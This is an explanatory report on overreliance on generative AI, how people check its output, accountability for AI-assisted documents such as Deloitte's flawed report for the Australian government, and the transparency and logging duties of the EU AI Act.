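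Sun divides the remedies for overreliance into those that help people understand the AI and its reliability, for example through explanations, and those that make people consider the evidence for themselves. The second group includes cognitive forcing, in which the product makes it harder to accept a recommendation quickly, perhaps by delaying it or requiring users to commit to their own answer first. The rationale, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), is that people tend to save mental effort and prefer quick judgements to analysis.

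Buçinca and colleagues concluded in 2021 that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance in AI-assisted decisions. Liu and colleagues point out that it also takes extra effort and risks underreliance. Users may not welcome it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which people preferred automatic assistance because it was easier, even though it was worse for their thinking.

A first guess is less useful when the person making it knows little about the subject. On Kim's questions, most people would have guessed wrong, and some would then have rejected Theta's correct answers. The radiologists at Urbanside formed their own opinions first, but only the department with enough time and detailed scans regularly made use of disagreements with the AI. For the briefing, it may make sense to ask an industry specialist for a first estimate of the market's size, but not a manager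 who has no idea how big it is.

### What people say about checking

People's own accounts of their checking habits are more reassuring. In May 2025 Kelley and colleagues, from Google and the research arm of the Ad Council, an American non-profit advertising organisation, surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States. An open question asked whether they checked AI results, and if so, why and how. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 669 (75%) said they checked at least sometimes. They made up 45% of the whole sample, but more than a third of the sample did not use generative AI at all.

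This 75% could be accurate, not exaggerated, even though only 39% of Kim's participants ever opened a source. Someone who checks one output in ten can truthfully answer "sometimes", yet has about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of opening no source across four questions. Kim's participants also had little to lose from a wrong answer about mammals. The survey shows that most people accept that they should check, but an answer of "at least sometimes" is little evidence of whether anyone checked a particular document.

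Some people said they checked work that would go to a client or might embarrass them. Others said that checking defeated the purpose of using AI to save time, or that they had stopped checking as their trust grew. Eleven per cent said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Checking only then will catch an absurd figure but miss the two false claims in the briefing, which read like the rest. Kelley and colleagues note that people's inclination to check may change as mistakes become rarer or subtler.

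Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 times they had used generative AI at work. People who were more confident that the AI could do the task reported less critical thinking, while people who were more confident in their own ability reported more. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, add that people in Lee's survey who were more confident in their ability to evaluate the output also reported more critical thinking, but general trust in AI was not a significant predictor.

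Less scrutiny is sometimes reasonable. A worker who is confident in an AI's spelling corrections and reads them quickly is probably using time well. Because Lee and colleagues asked people about their own thinking, their survey can't show whether the outputs that got less scrutiny contained more errors. The survey also shows only associations, and *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025) describes research into what causes people to think less critically as still under way.

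Visani Scozzi and colleagues could compare what people said about checking AI output with what they did, though with only 16 researchers. The participants spent half an hour on tasks they had already planned to do with an AI, such as finding literature or summarising a paper, and described their thoughts aloud. They didn't know the study was about checking. They said verification was essential to academic work, and many opened sources and searched for references. But six noticed inaccuracies and accepted them without further checks. One saw that the AI had written GPT-4 where the paper said GPT-4V, and decided it "kind of doesn't matter" for the purpose.

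Another researcher, who had received inaccurate quotations from AI before, looked up one quotation, found it in the paper and left the next two unchecked. Neither of the two researchers who used Gemini tried its built-in double-check function. Several put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or a dataset. That may be efficient, since much of what people read never ends up in a final document, but a half-hour recording can't show whether they went back. By the time they needed the information, they may have forgotten which notes they hadn't checked.

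Interviews can uncover checking procedures that a survey or a short recording would miss. For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people from 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria between July and October 2023. They use the term "release work" for making a draft defensible before it reaches a client. A librarian at a Kenyan law firm checked with the official gazette and the government printers whether Parliament had changed the legislation. A sales manager whose AI supplied only dead links searched separately for references to support its text. A financial consultant gave the same prompt to three AI tools and compared the answers.

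In these accounts, people checked most carefully when an outsider might challenge the work. The tools were early ones. Abdulhamid and colleagues also relied on what people told them, so their interviews don't show how often people checked or how many errors they caught. The same limitation applies to Moss and colleagues' interviews with 17 chip engineers. The engineers' confidence rested on tests and code reviews that their company carried out anyway, which makes their account easier to believe than a general claim to be careful.

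People may describe how they work more accurately than how often they check. After each of Liu's tasks, participants explained their approach. One with low overreliance reported having "a rough outline" in mind before using the AI, while some with high overreliance said they had asked it for a ranking and copied it. These accounts fit the logs, but they are not fully independent evidence because Liu and colleagues also used them to interpret the logs. A manager who wants to know how an analyst checked a briefing will probably learn more from asking "what did you do first?" than "did you check it?"

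### Expertise

A reader who knows an industry can spot a wrong market size without looking it up, knows which claims to check more closely and can judge whether a source is good. Moss and colleagues mention that experienced engineers have a sense of what looks right or wrong in code, but find it hard to put into words. A trainer in Nigeria's power sector told Abdulhamid and colleagues that when people use AI outside their own field, "you cannot review it, you cannot check".

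The academic researchers' behaviour supports this. When they summarised papers they already knew, they checked selectively, often because something clashed with what they remembered. They frequently accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers without checking, although they were least able to judge these. They also sometimes relied on what they knew instead of checking, as when one researcher accepted a suggestion because it mentioned a familiar concept and author. A Nigerian business owner said AI had helped them contribute more to a proposal in an unfamiliar field than people with experience had, but Abdulhamid and colleagues note that an interview can't establish whether the proposal was sound.

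This evidence comes from small groups and from people's own accounts. None of these studies gave experts and beginners the same faulty documents and counted how many errors each group found. Experts would probably find more, but a company deciding who should review its briefings needs to know how many more. The people who gain most from AI may also be the least able to check its output. Abdulhamid and colleagues cite research on customer support in which AI assistance helped novices far more than very experienced workers.

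Many people worry that expertise will erode. An analyst who has built 50 market estimates by hand has learned where the figures come from and which assumptions tend to go wrong. Juniors who only approve estimates built by an AI may never learn this, and in ten years the company may have no one who can tell a good estimate from a bad one.

Some evidence supports the first step of this argument. Lee's respondents reported putting in less mental effort and described a shift from doing tasks to overseeing them. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* also cites a study that recorded brain activity during essay writing and found signs of lower effort in people who had AI assistance. However, these effects occurred during a task and don't necessarily mean that people lose skills over time. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* suggests that the shift to overseeing may reduce opportunities to develop judgement,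 which is a reasonable conjecture, but the survey didn't measure it.

A junior who reviews 200 AI-written estimates and is told each time which errors they missed might learn faster than one who builds 50 by hand. Without that feedback, the junior may mainly learn that approving estimates causes no trouble. A company with enough trainees could test this by having half of them build estimates by hand for the first year while the other half review generated ones, then giving both groups the same reports with planted errors. A meaningful result might take several years, but companies have to decide now how much of the underlying work to leave with their juniors.

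## Accountability for unexplained outputs

Suppose the manager approves the briefing and the company opens an office in the new market. Sales are half what everyone expected, because one of the two false claims was the size of the market. The board asks what went wrong. The manager doesn't know why the model produced that figure, the analyst only typed the prompt, and the supplier warned in its terms of use that the model makes mistakes.

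### What accountability requires

The political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability in 2007 as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Here the manager is the actor and the board is the forum. If the board accepts a short apology without asking questions, or has no power to act on the answers, there is little accountability.

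Responsibility, liability and transparency are different. The manager was responsible for the briefing from the moment it arrived, even if nobody ever asks about it. Liability is a legal duty to pay or accept a penalty. It may not depend on any explanation, as when a manufacturer has to compensate people for a defective product even though it took every care. Transparency means information is available. The company could publish every prompt its employees write, but this would not hold anyone to account unless someone read the prompts and could act on them.

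In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing, and an office that uses generative AI can easily have all of them. First, when many hands contribute to a result, nobody may control the whole. For example, the IT department may choose the model, a search program may fetch an old report, an analyst may write the prompt and a manager may sign off the result. Second, people treat bugs as a fact of life, so "AI hallucinates" starts to sound like an excuse. Third, they blame the computer, as when an analyst says that ChatGPT got it wrong and considers the matter closed. Fourth, companies sell software while disclaiming liability for what it does.

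Andreas Matthias, another philosopher, argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a responsibility gap, because nobody can predict or control their behaviour well enough to deserve the blame for it. For example, an AI agent that negotiates with a company's customers might learn from past deals to promise delivery dates that nobody authorised or foresaw. The gap seems narrower for the briefing, because the manager could have predicted that some claims would be false, though not which ones, and still chose to rely on them.

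The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite mistake of blaming a person who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people who introduced it. For example, a junior employee who has to approve 200 AI-written letters a day has less than two and a half minutes for each. If the company disciplines the employee when a bad letter goes out, the workload that led to the mistake stays the same.

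Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, proposes that every AI output have a named human owner, so that it is clear before any failure who is responsible. This would help with the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible. But an owner who lacks the time, skill or power to reject an output is in a moral crumple zone, where they may be blamed for failures they had little control over. Bara has not yet tested the proposal in a real team.

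*Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) argues that an organisation will keep evidence, review and sign-off in-house when outputs are costly to verify or responsibility is hard to transfer, even if an outside AI agent does much of the work. For example, a law firm might let an outside tool produce drafts but keep control of what the firm files in court. The paper illustrates this theory with examples but does not test it.

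### Does opacity undermine accountability?

The case against relying on opaque systems can be put as a short argument:

1. To be accountable for an output, a person must be able to give the reasons for it.
2. People who use an opaque system cannot give the reasons for its outputs.
3. So people who use an opaque system cannot be accountable for its outputs.

However, "the reasons for it" can mean either what caused the model to write 12% or what justifies someone in believing that sales grew by 12%. The manager usually can't give the causes, but the board doesn't need them. Under Bovens's definition, actors must justify their own conduct, and the manager's conduct was to rely on the figure. The manager can give the board a good answer without knowing anything about language models: "I opened the trade association's report, and the figure is on page 30." If "reasons" means causes, the first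 premise is false in a case like this, and if it means justification, the second premise is false whenever someone has checked the output properly.

*Accountability of Generative AI* (Nakao, 2025) gives more weight to causes. Nakao holds that essentially nobody can answer for a model's output, in the sense of explaining it, because even experts can't fully trace why the model produced it. In one of Nakao's examples, an organisation's results change after it rewrites a prompt. If the supplier may have altered the model in the same week, nobody can tell which change was responsible. This is a real loss, especially for whoever has to prevent the error from recurring, but the manager can still justify a decision to rely on a figure.

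Nakao also argues that transparency can improve accountability but isn't sufficient for it. Accountability has to hold between all the people who design, supply and use a system, and making the model transparent doesn't settle who must answer to whom. If generative AI can't be made transparent, Nakao sees two options. Society could ban it, at least from public or high-risk decisions, or keep using it as people use natural phenomena they only partly understand. The second option requires some assurance about which inputs lead to which outputs. Society demands clinical trials before a new medicine is sold, but lets a chemical plant run until there are signs of harm. Nakao notes that people don't agree on which approach to take with generative AI, and wants ordinary citizens to help decide.

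Asking people to account for what they checked also has limits. A manager who had ten minutes to check 40 claims can only say "I didn't check most of them". That honest answer should lead the board to ask who set the deadline. When several people work on the same output, the analyst may have assumed that the manager would check it, while the manager assumed that the analyst already had, so neither can describe a check that took place.

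The reply is weakest where there is no known correct answer to check an output against. For example, nobody can look up whether a rejected job applicant would have done well. The company can still point to the system's record on similar cases, but an applicant may reasonably want more. People affected by a decision often need to know the actual reason for it so that they can correct a mistake, change something or complain of unfair treatment.

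### Explaining someone else's decision

Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *‘Let Me Explain’*, studied employees who had to give reasons for decisions an AI had made. The systems were predictive, not generative, and the employees could not easily overrule them. The researchers observed and interviewed loan consultants at a large German bank, seed sorters at a plant-breeding company and recruiters at a consumer goods firm.

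At the bank, consultants entered a customer's details and clicked a button. If the system rejected the loan, it produced a page of reasons that often puzzled the consultants. One asked how someone with an above-average income and no debts could have an "unstable financial situation". Consultants were also afraid of looking unnecessary, so they kept the screen turned away from the customer and gave their own reasons, such as a new income threshold due to inflation. One told a customer that he must have a bad credit history. The customer said he had no outstanding debts, but the consultant insisted.

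These consultants readily gave explanations that were plausible but unfaithful. This probably did more harm than saying "I don't know", since the customer might go looking for a credit entry that doesn't exist. Customers rarely challenged the consultants, because most applied for a loan only once or a few times over several years, assumed that the consultant knew best, and could try another bank.

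The seed sorters started out in the same way, citing colour or size when a machine rejected a batch, even if that wasn't why it had been rejected. But they dealt with the same supply chain managers every week, and the managers complained that "colour" didn't help them decide which country to send a batch to. The sorters began to study the machine's images, ran small projects to see which features went with poor growth in the field, and discussed the images with the managers at weekly meetings. This gave them evidence about the seeds, though they still couldn't fully explain the model.

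Unlike the bank's consultants, the recruiters put the AI's scores and graphs at the centre of their presentations, because senior managers had never thought much of their judgement. One recruiter admitted to having "no clue" why the system had picked out particular personality traits.

Mayer and colleagues attribute these differences to how much clients respected the experts' knowledge and how often the two sides met. That is a reasonable reading but not a firm result, because there was only one organisation of each kind. It fits Bovens's definition well, since the forum that could ask more questions got better answers. But a better explanation can also protect people from having to answer. Supply chain managers used the sorters' images to reject some buyers' complaints and refuse refunds, though a convincing image doesn't prove that the buyer was wrong.

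### Artificial certainty

A forum may also ask too few questions because the output looks like a fact. Leonardi and Leavell (2026), in *Knowing Enough to Be Dangerous*, call this "artificial certainty", the illusion that a complex future is knowable because a system has depicted it in detail. They studied two regional planning organisations in the western United States, which they call Ocean and Mountain. Both used UrbanSim, a simulation program that uses machine learning to predict a policy's effects 20 years ahead, down to single parcels of land. The research included 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026).

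Ocean's planners showed the public as much detail as possible, used 3D graphics and spoke of what "will happen". Their audiences came to treat the simulation as reality and saw little need for the planners. Mountain's planners used ordinary charts, held back detail and presented the program as one tool among several. This took deliberate restraint, because the program's most speculative scenarios looked as polished as its more reliable ones. Mountain's audiences continued to distinguish the model from the future and to rely on the planners to interpret it.

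The study compares only two organisations, and its main outcome is the planners' authority rather than their accountability. Mountain also limited public participation in the modelling. That may have kept expectations realistic, but it probably left outsiders less able to challenge the planners' assumptions.

The briefing should show both its uncertainty and its working. A board that reads "the market is worth €24 million" has nothing obvious to ask about, but if the briefing gives the value as "between €12 million and €24 million, depending on whether 1.5% or 3% of households buy", somebody will probably ask which percentage is right.

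### Concealed use of AI

People can't ask how an employee checked an AI's work if they don't know the employee used one. In *The Fabricated Front*, Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026) looked for concealment in 1,250 interviews about AI at work that Anthropic had conducted with its own model as the interviewer. A software developer described colleagues who shared AI tools openly with each other but hid them from management. The developer had finished one task in 16 minutes and kept the rest of the day free without telling the employer. A nursery teacher had an AI write daily observations for parents in the teacher's own style, and didn't tell colleagues because of the stigma.

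The researchers distinguish five things that AI can hide from a worker's audience: whose voice a text expresses, whether the worker can stand behind it, whether the worker was unsure, whether they were paying attention and how much effort they made. Voice came up in 62% of the interviews and the ability to stand behind the work in 45%. These figures include people who were trying to avoid the problem and people who described something that could hide information but never mentioned hiding it, so they don't measure the share of workers who conceal AI use. Of the interviews in which voice came up, only 29% included an explicit mention of the concern.

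For voice and the ability to stand behind the work, Van Nuenen and colleagues counted 344 cases of workers resisting the loss of information and 464 of workers creating or allowing it. For uncertainty, attention and effort, the counts were 50 and 822. Workers often made sure that a text sounded like them or that its references were real, but seldom minded if it hid how little they had done or understood. The researchers suggest that this is partly because readers can spot an odd style or a false reference, but can't tell from a finished memo that effort was missing.

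A language model did most of the sorting. Human coders agreed with it fairly well overall, but poorly on whether workers could vouch for their output, the category that matters most for accountability. The interviews also record only what people told an AI, which may differ from what they did at work.

Concealing the use of AI is sometimes harmless, and an employer may have no right to know that an employee used it to rewrite an email. The case of a project lead who used AI to take meeting notes is more serious. The AI sometimes left out who had agreed to do a task, or recorded a passing remark as a task. Colleagues paid less attention because they expected notes, and some stopped attending, so fewer people could correct the record of who had promised what.

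Requiring employees to disclose any use of AI is unlikely to fix this. Van Nuenen and colleagues cite research in which disclosure lowered trust, which gives employees a reason to stay quiet. Where nearly everyone uses AI, a manager also learns very little from a disclosure. Van Nuenen and colleagues recommend deciding which parts of a job a person must do and who is entitled to inspect them. For the briefing, the company could require the analyst to open every source personally and record the page number.

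### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025. Emails in DEWR's *Documents Released Under FOI* (2025) show that an official had checked the footnotes three days earlier and listed several broken links as formatting issues. This check could not have exposed the invented works that the report cited, because their footnotes had no links.

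On 22 August a journalist from the *Australian Financial Review* contacted DEWR with a list of errors from a welfare academic. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) credits Christopher Rudge with identifying them. Deloitte's report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It cited one of them in six footnotes, with page numbers. It also cited a nonexistent article by Carolyn Adams and gave the wrong title for one by Terry Carney. Five days later the journalist asked about a quotation from a judge, which Deloitte had attributed to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that had no such paragraphs.

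Deloitte's account changed as the questions continued. On 22 August it proposed to tell the press that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources", and assured DEWR that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list. On 2 September, Deloitte (2025) disclosed in a letter to the Department of Finance that its team had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to shorten a summary of a court case. Staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. On 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted in a letter of apology from its Australian chief executive that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

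DEWR had agreed to one use of AI. After considering a proposal that set out the risks, it had let Deloitte analyse computer code with a ChatGPT-based tool on DEWR's own servers. The errors came from tools used for two small publishing tasks, which nobody had mentioned to DEWR. In a letter included in DEWR's *Documents released under FOI* (2025), a deputy secretary objected to Deloitte's statement that it had told DEWR the cause of the errors. She wrote that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed references but had never attributed them to AI. When Deloitte corrected the report, it added a note on the code-analysis tool, but the changes it listed for DEWR did not include a note on the tools that had caused the errors.

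The sources cited in the corrected report may not be the ones its claims were based on. Deloitte replaced all six references to the nonexistent Crawford book with a chapter that Crawford had co-written, and replaced the Adams article on social security with one about the Australian information commissioner's office. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that staff had given the AI a complete list of sources, so the tool may have garbled references to real works. This seems likely for the Carney article, where the journal and issue were right. But if someone found a replacement afterwards, it can support the claim without having been the basis for it.

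DEWR's check of the references was also uneven. The department marked the same misnumbered ombudsman's report as needing review in one footnote and as accurate in another. It accepted references to interview records because they were on file, although the public cannot read them. Deloitte maintains that the errors did not affect its findings. This may be true, but readers can't confirm it for findings based on those interviews.

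DEWR asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of its contract, which was worth about A$440,000. The instalment was A$97,587.11 including tax, or about 22% of the total, though some headlines make the refund sound much bigger. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte paid it. The Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) criticises the amount, gives the same refund figure from a Senate hearing, and adds that the Department of Finance had learned of the errors from the media. By December the government was reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records another correction to the report on 3 February 2026.

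This was accountability in Bovens's sense, though slow and incomplete. Deloitte had to explain itself, several forums questioned it, and it lost money and reputation. Nobody needed to know why the model had invented a book. DEWR wanted to know which tools Deloitte had used, what it had used them for and who had checked the results, and Deloitte could answer these questions. The main obstacles were undisclosed use and poor checking, not the opacity of the model.

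### Other public cases

Later in 2025 a Canadian news site, *The Independent*, found references to nonexistent research in a health workforce plan by Deloitte. The province of Newfoundland and Labrador had paid almost C$1.6 million for the plan. Deloitte's Canadian firm said it stood by its recommendations and had used AI only to support a small number of citations. As in Australia, outsiders found errors that both the consultants and the client had missed.

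The consequences were more severe for Craig Guildford, the chief constable of West Midlands Police in England. His force had supported a ban on fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham in November 2025. Its evidence cited an earlier match against West Ham that had never taken place. Guildford told members of Parliament that the force did not use AI, then wrote to them in January 2026 that the false match had come from Microsoft Copilot. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in him, and he retired within days. The hallucination was not the only cause, because inspectors had found other serious faults in the force's evidence. Guildford had also made matters worse by giving Parliament a wrong answer, which he did because he didn't know how his officers had produced the document.

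In court, the opposing side has a strong incentive to look up every case a lawyer cites. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of well over a thousand decisions involving AI-invented material. Large firms with plenty of staff have this problem too. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of New York's best-known law firms, had to apologise to a court in April 2026.

None of this gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are. A thousand cases would be 0.1% of a million filings but 10% of ten thousand. The number of exposed cases also depends on how hard people look. GPTZero, which found several cases at consulting firms, sells AI-detection software and benefits from the publicity. This affects which reports get examined, but it is no reason to dismiss the findings, since anyone can confirm that a cited paper doesn't exist. Outsiders rarely examine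 private reports. Invented references are also unusually easy to prove, whereas a wrong estimate of a market's size may never be discovered.

### Do sanctions keep people checking?

Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, argues that people stop checking when it no longer pays. In Cao's model, checking is worthwhile roughly when

g × Δq ≥ c,

where g is how reliably a check separates good work from bad (from 0 to 1), Δq is the value at stake and c is the cost of the check. Cao's main concern is whether evaluators can still recognise work that took years of learning, but the same reasoning applies to errors. Penalties increase what is at stake, and Cao believes that this is why lawyers still check AI-generated briefs.

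Suppose 5% of AI-drafted filings contain an invented case, a check costs $900 and catches 90% of them, and the other side notices 80% of those that get through. A check then prevents a penalty in 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 3.6% of filings, so it pays for itself if the penalty, including lost clients as well as fines, is above $25,000. If a consulting firm faces the same figures but outsiders notice only 10% of the errors that get through, the penalty would have to exceed $200,000. The chance of discovery therefore matters as much as the size of the penalty, which may be why Cao finds that checking is better in the courts than in fields where nobody looks for mistakes.

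Cao shows that courts have imposed sanctions and that some require lawyers to certify their use of AI, but does not measure how many lawyers check its output. The growing number of court cases proves that some lawyers still file without checking, but not how many. The total could rise even if most lawyers had become more careful, because more of them use AI and more opponents look for its mistakes.

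Sanctions also do little where people who submit work have nothing to lose. Cao describes the open-source project cURL, which paid rewards for reports of security flaws. In 2025 about 20% of the reports it received were AI-generated, and only about 5% of all reports were valid. The maintainer considered ending the payments, which would remove the incentive to send poor reports but might also discourage some good ones.

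A company can increase the chance of discovery by rechecking some of its own work instead of waiting for an opponent or a journalist to find errors. If the consulting firm thoroughly rechecked a random fifth of its finished reports, and outsiders still noticed 10% of the errors in the rest, the chance of discovering an error would rise from 10% to 28%. The penalty needed to make checking worthwhile would fall from $200,000 to about $71,000. The firm would also find many of the errors before its clients did, and could see whether they came from careless reviewers or from reviewers who had 200 documents to approve that day.

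## Records, disclosure and legal duties

A consulting firm that rechecks its finished reports needs to know who checked which claims the first time. Much of the material that companies publish or file for transparency doesn't include this information.

### Four kinds of transparency

People use the word for at least four things, and each helps with a different question.

| Kind | Example | Question it helps to answer |
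|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A note that a language model drafted the briefing | A client asks: did AI have a part in this? |
| Documentation | A supplier's test results and list of known weaknesses | A buyer or auditor asks: what does this system generally do well or badly? |
| Records | The saved prompt, sources and checks for one briefing | An auditor asks: what happened in this case, and who did what? |
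| Reasons | A letter explaining why a bank refused a loan | An applicant asks: why did I get this decision, and can I challenge it? |

A client who reads that a language model helped with a report knows to ask about checks, but doesn't know whether anyone checked it. In the Deloitte case, DEWR knew about one use of AI but couldn't tell where the invented books had come from without a record of which tools had handled the references. Even a perfect record might not help a rejected loan applicant, who mainly wants to know which facts about them mattered and whether those facts were right. None of the four creates accountability unless someone asks questions and can act on the answers.

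### A record of one generated document

A useful record of the 40-claim briefing would contain:

- the product, the exact model version and the settings
- the full prompt, including uploaded files, earlier messages and any standing instructions the company had added
- dated copies of the retrieved documents, because a link may lead to different text next month
- the output exactly as the model wrote it
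- every later edit, with the name of the person or AI tool that made it
- the checks, meaning who compared which claim with which page, and what they found
- the name of the person who approved the briefing, the date and the version they approved.

Software can save most of this automatically, but the list of checks usually depends on people writing down what they did.

Suppose the manager's record lists checks on 12 claims, and both false claims are among the other 28. One false claim is that the market grew by 12%. The saved copy of the trade association's report gives 12% for online sales and 8% for the whole market, so an auditor can find the error in a few minutes. The auditor can also see that the 12% was already in the model's output, which means the analyst didn't introduce the error while editing.

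The other false claim is that the market is worth €24 million. The saved output contains the calculation, including the assumption that 3% of households buy the product, but none of the retrieved documents gives that rate. The auditor can therefore tell from the record that the claim has no source, but would have to look elsewhere to find that the true rate is 1.5%.

The record also doesn't establish that the 26 remaining unchecked claims are true, although they are. It doesn't prove that the manager read the 12 pages they listed, or that the search found the best sources. It doesn't show why the model chose the online figure either, since even a saved chain of thought may not describe what produced the answer.

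An organisation that saves only the prompt may not be able to reproduce the output later, because the software may draw different tokens, the supplier may have changed or withdrawn the model, and a new search may find different pages. The output can vary even if the software always chooses the most probable token, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of addition can affect the result. With rounding to three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A server that processes many customers' requests together may add numbers in a different order when it is busy. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the text may then change.

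A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can avoid most differences between runs by keeping the model, software, documents and random numbers fixed. For everyone else, a rerun that gives a different figure doesn't show that anyone tampered with the original.

### Developers' documentation

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish a model card with each model, a short document stating the model's intended uses, its test results and the conditions in which it performs worse. Leading developers now also publish system cards, which cover the whole product, including its safeguards. These documents can help a company choose a product and decide which tasks need more checking, but they can't help it find the false claims in a particular briefing.

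Developers differ greatly in what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as training data and computing power, and the rest cover the model itself and its use after release. The researchers asked 23 companies for transparency reports, and gathered the information themselves for six of the 13 they scored. They used AI agents to help with the search and reviewed everything the agents found.

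The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, those two companies shared no information about their training data, their models' risks or what they did to reduce those risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among seven companies in the middle group, which averaged 36.

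The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team made several indicators harder to satisfy and that four of the 13 companies were new to the index. Some of the decline does reflect companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

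The index measures disclosure, so a company could score well by publishing its test results even if they were poor. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. This may be the most serious gap for a buyer, since overlap can inflate test results. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were considerably more transparent than the rest. This may be because business customers ask more questions, though Wan and colleagues mostly attribute the differences to how much each company prioritises transparency.

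### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, contains duties of all four kinds. Most of the demanding duties apply only to high-risk systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that Annex III of the Act covers areas such as recruitment, credit assessment, life and health insurance, education and law enforcement, while Annex I covers products such as medical devices and lifts. The Act calls the company that develops a system, or sells it under its own name, the provider, and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

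*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. These include the start and end of each use and the identity of the people who verified the results. The article has no such list for a tool that ranks job applicants, so it isn't obvious whether that tool's log must include the full prompt.

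*Article 13* requires instructions for use that state the accuracy a deployer can expect, how the provider measured it and the known circumstances that might reduce it. Under *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. But *Article 14* sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

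Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of decisions that deployers base on the output of a system covered by Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The right applies when the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation has to cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't have to reconstruct the model's computation.

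The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The table shows the position as of December 2026.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Supporting AI literacy among staff (Article 4) | 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Labelling certain published texts (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 |
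| Logs, instructions and oversight for systems in Annex III (Articles 12 to 14) | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for products in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Explaining individual decisions (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 formally, but probably 2 December 2027 in practice |

Before the postponement, Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), told consumers that the right to an explanation under Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026. That date formally still stands, because the postponement doesn't mention Article 86. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so someone who asks for an explanation today probably has no enforceable right to one.

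High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private employer's hiring tool could therefore stay outside the rules for years. If it runs on a language model that the supplier updates every few months, somebody will have to decide whether an update is a significant change.

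### Office documents outside these duties

None of these high-risk duties covers an ordinary market briefing, even after 2027. The labelling duty in Article 50 doesn't cover it either. The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on that article limit the duty for text to material published to inform the public on matters of public interest. A text on a company's internal network doesn't count as published. The guidelines also exclude a consultant's advice to a client on complying with regulations. That exclusion might not hold if the client were a ministry that published the advice, since public administration counts as a matter of public interest.

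A listed company that puts an AI-written report for investors on its website must label it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the Commission's standard, the reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, which means at least checking the facts. Correcting the grammar, having another AI system review the text or approving it after a quick glance doesn't count. If an AI tool changes the substance after sign-off, the exception no longer applies.

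The guidelines don't specify how many facts a reviewer has to check, so it is unclear whether checking five claims out of 40 would be enough. The exception also means that readers can't tell from a missing label whether nobody used AI or somebody used it and reviewed the result.

The AI literacy duty applies to a company whose employees write briefings with AI. But since July 2026 the company has only had to take measures to support its employees' literacy, and it does not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

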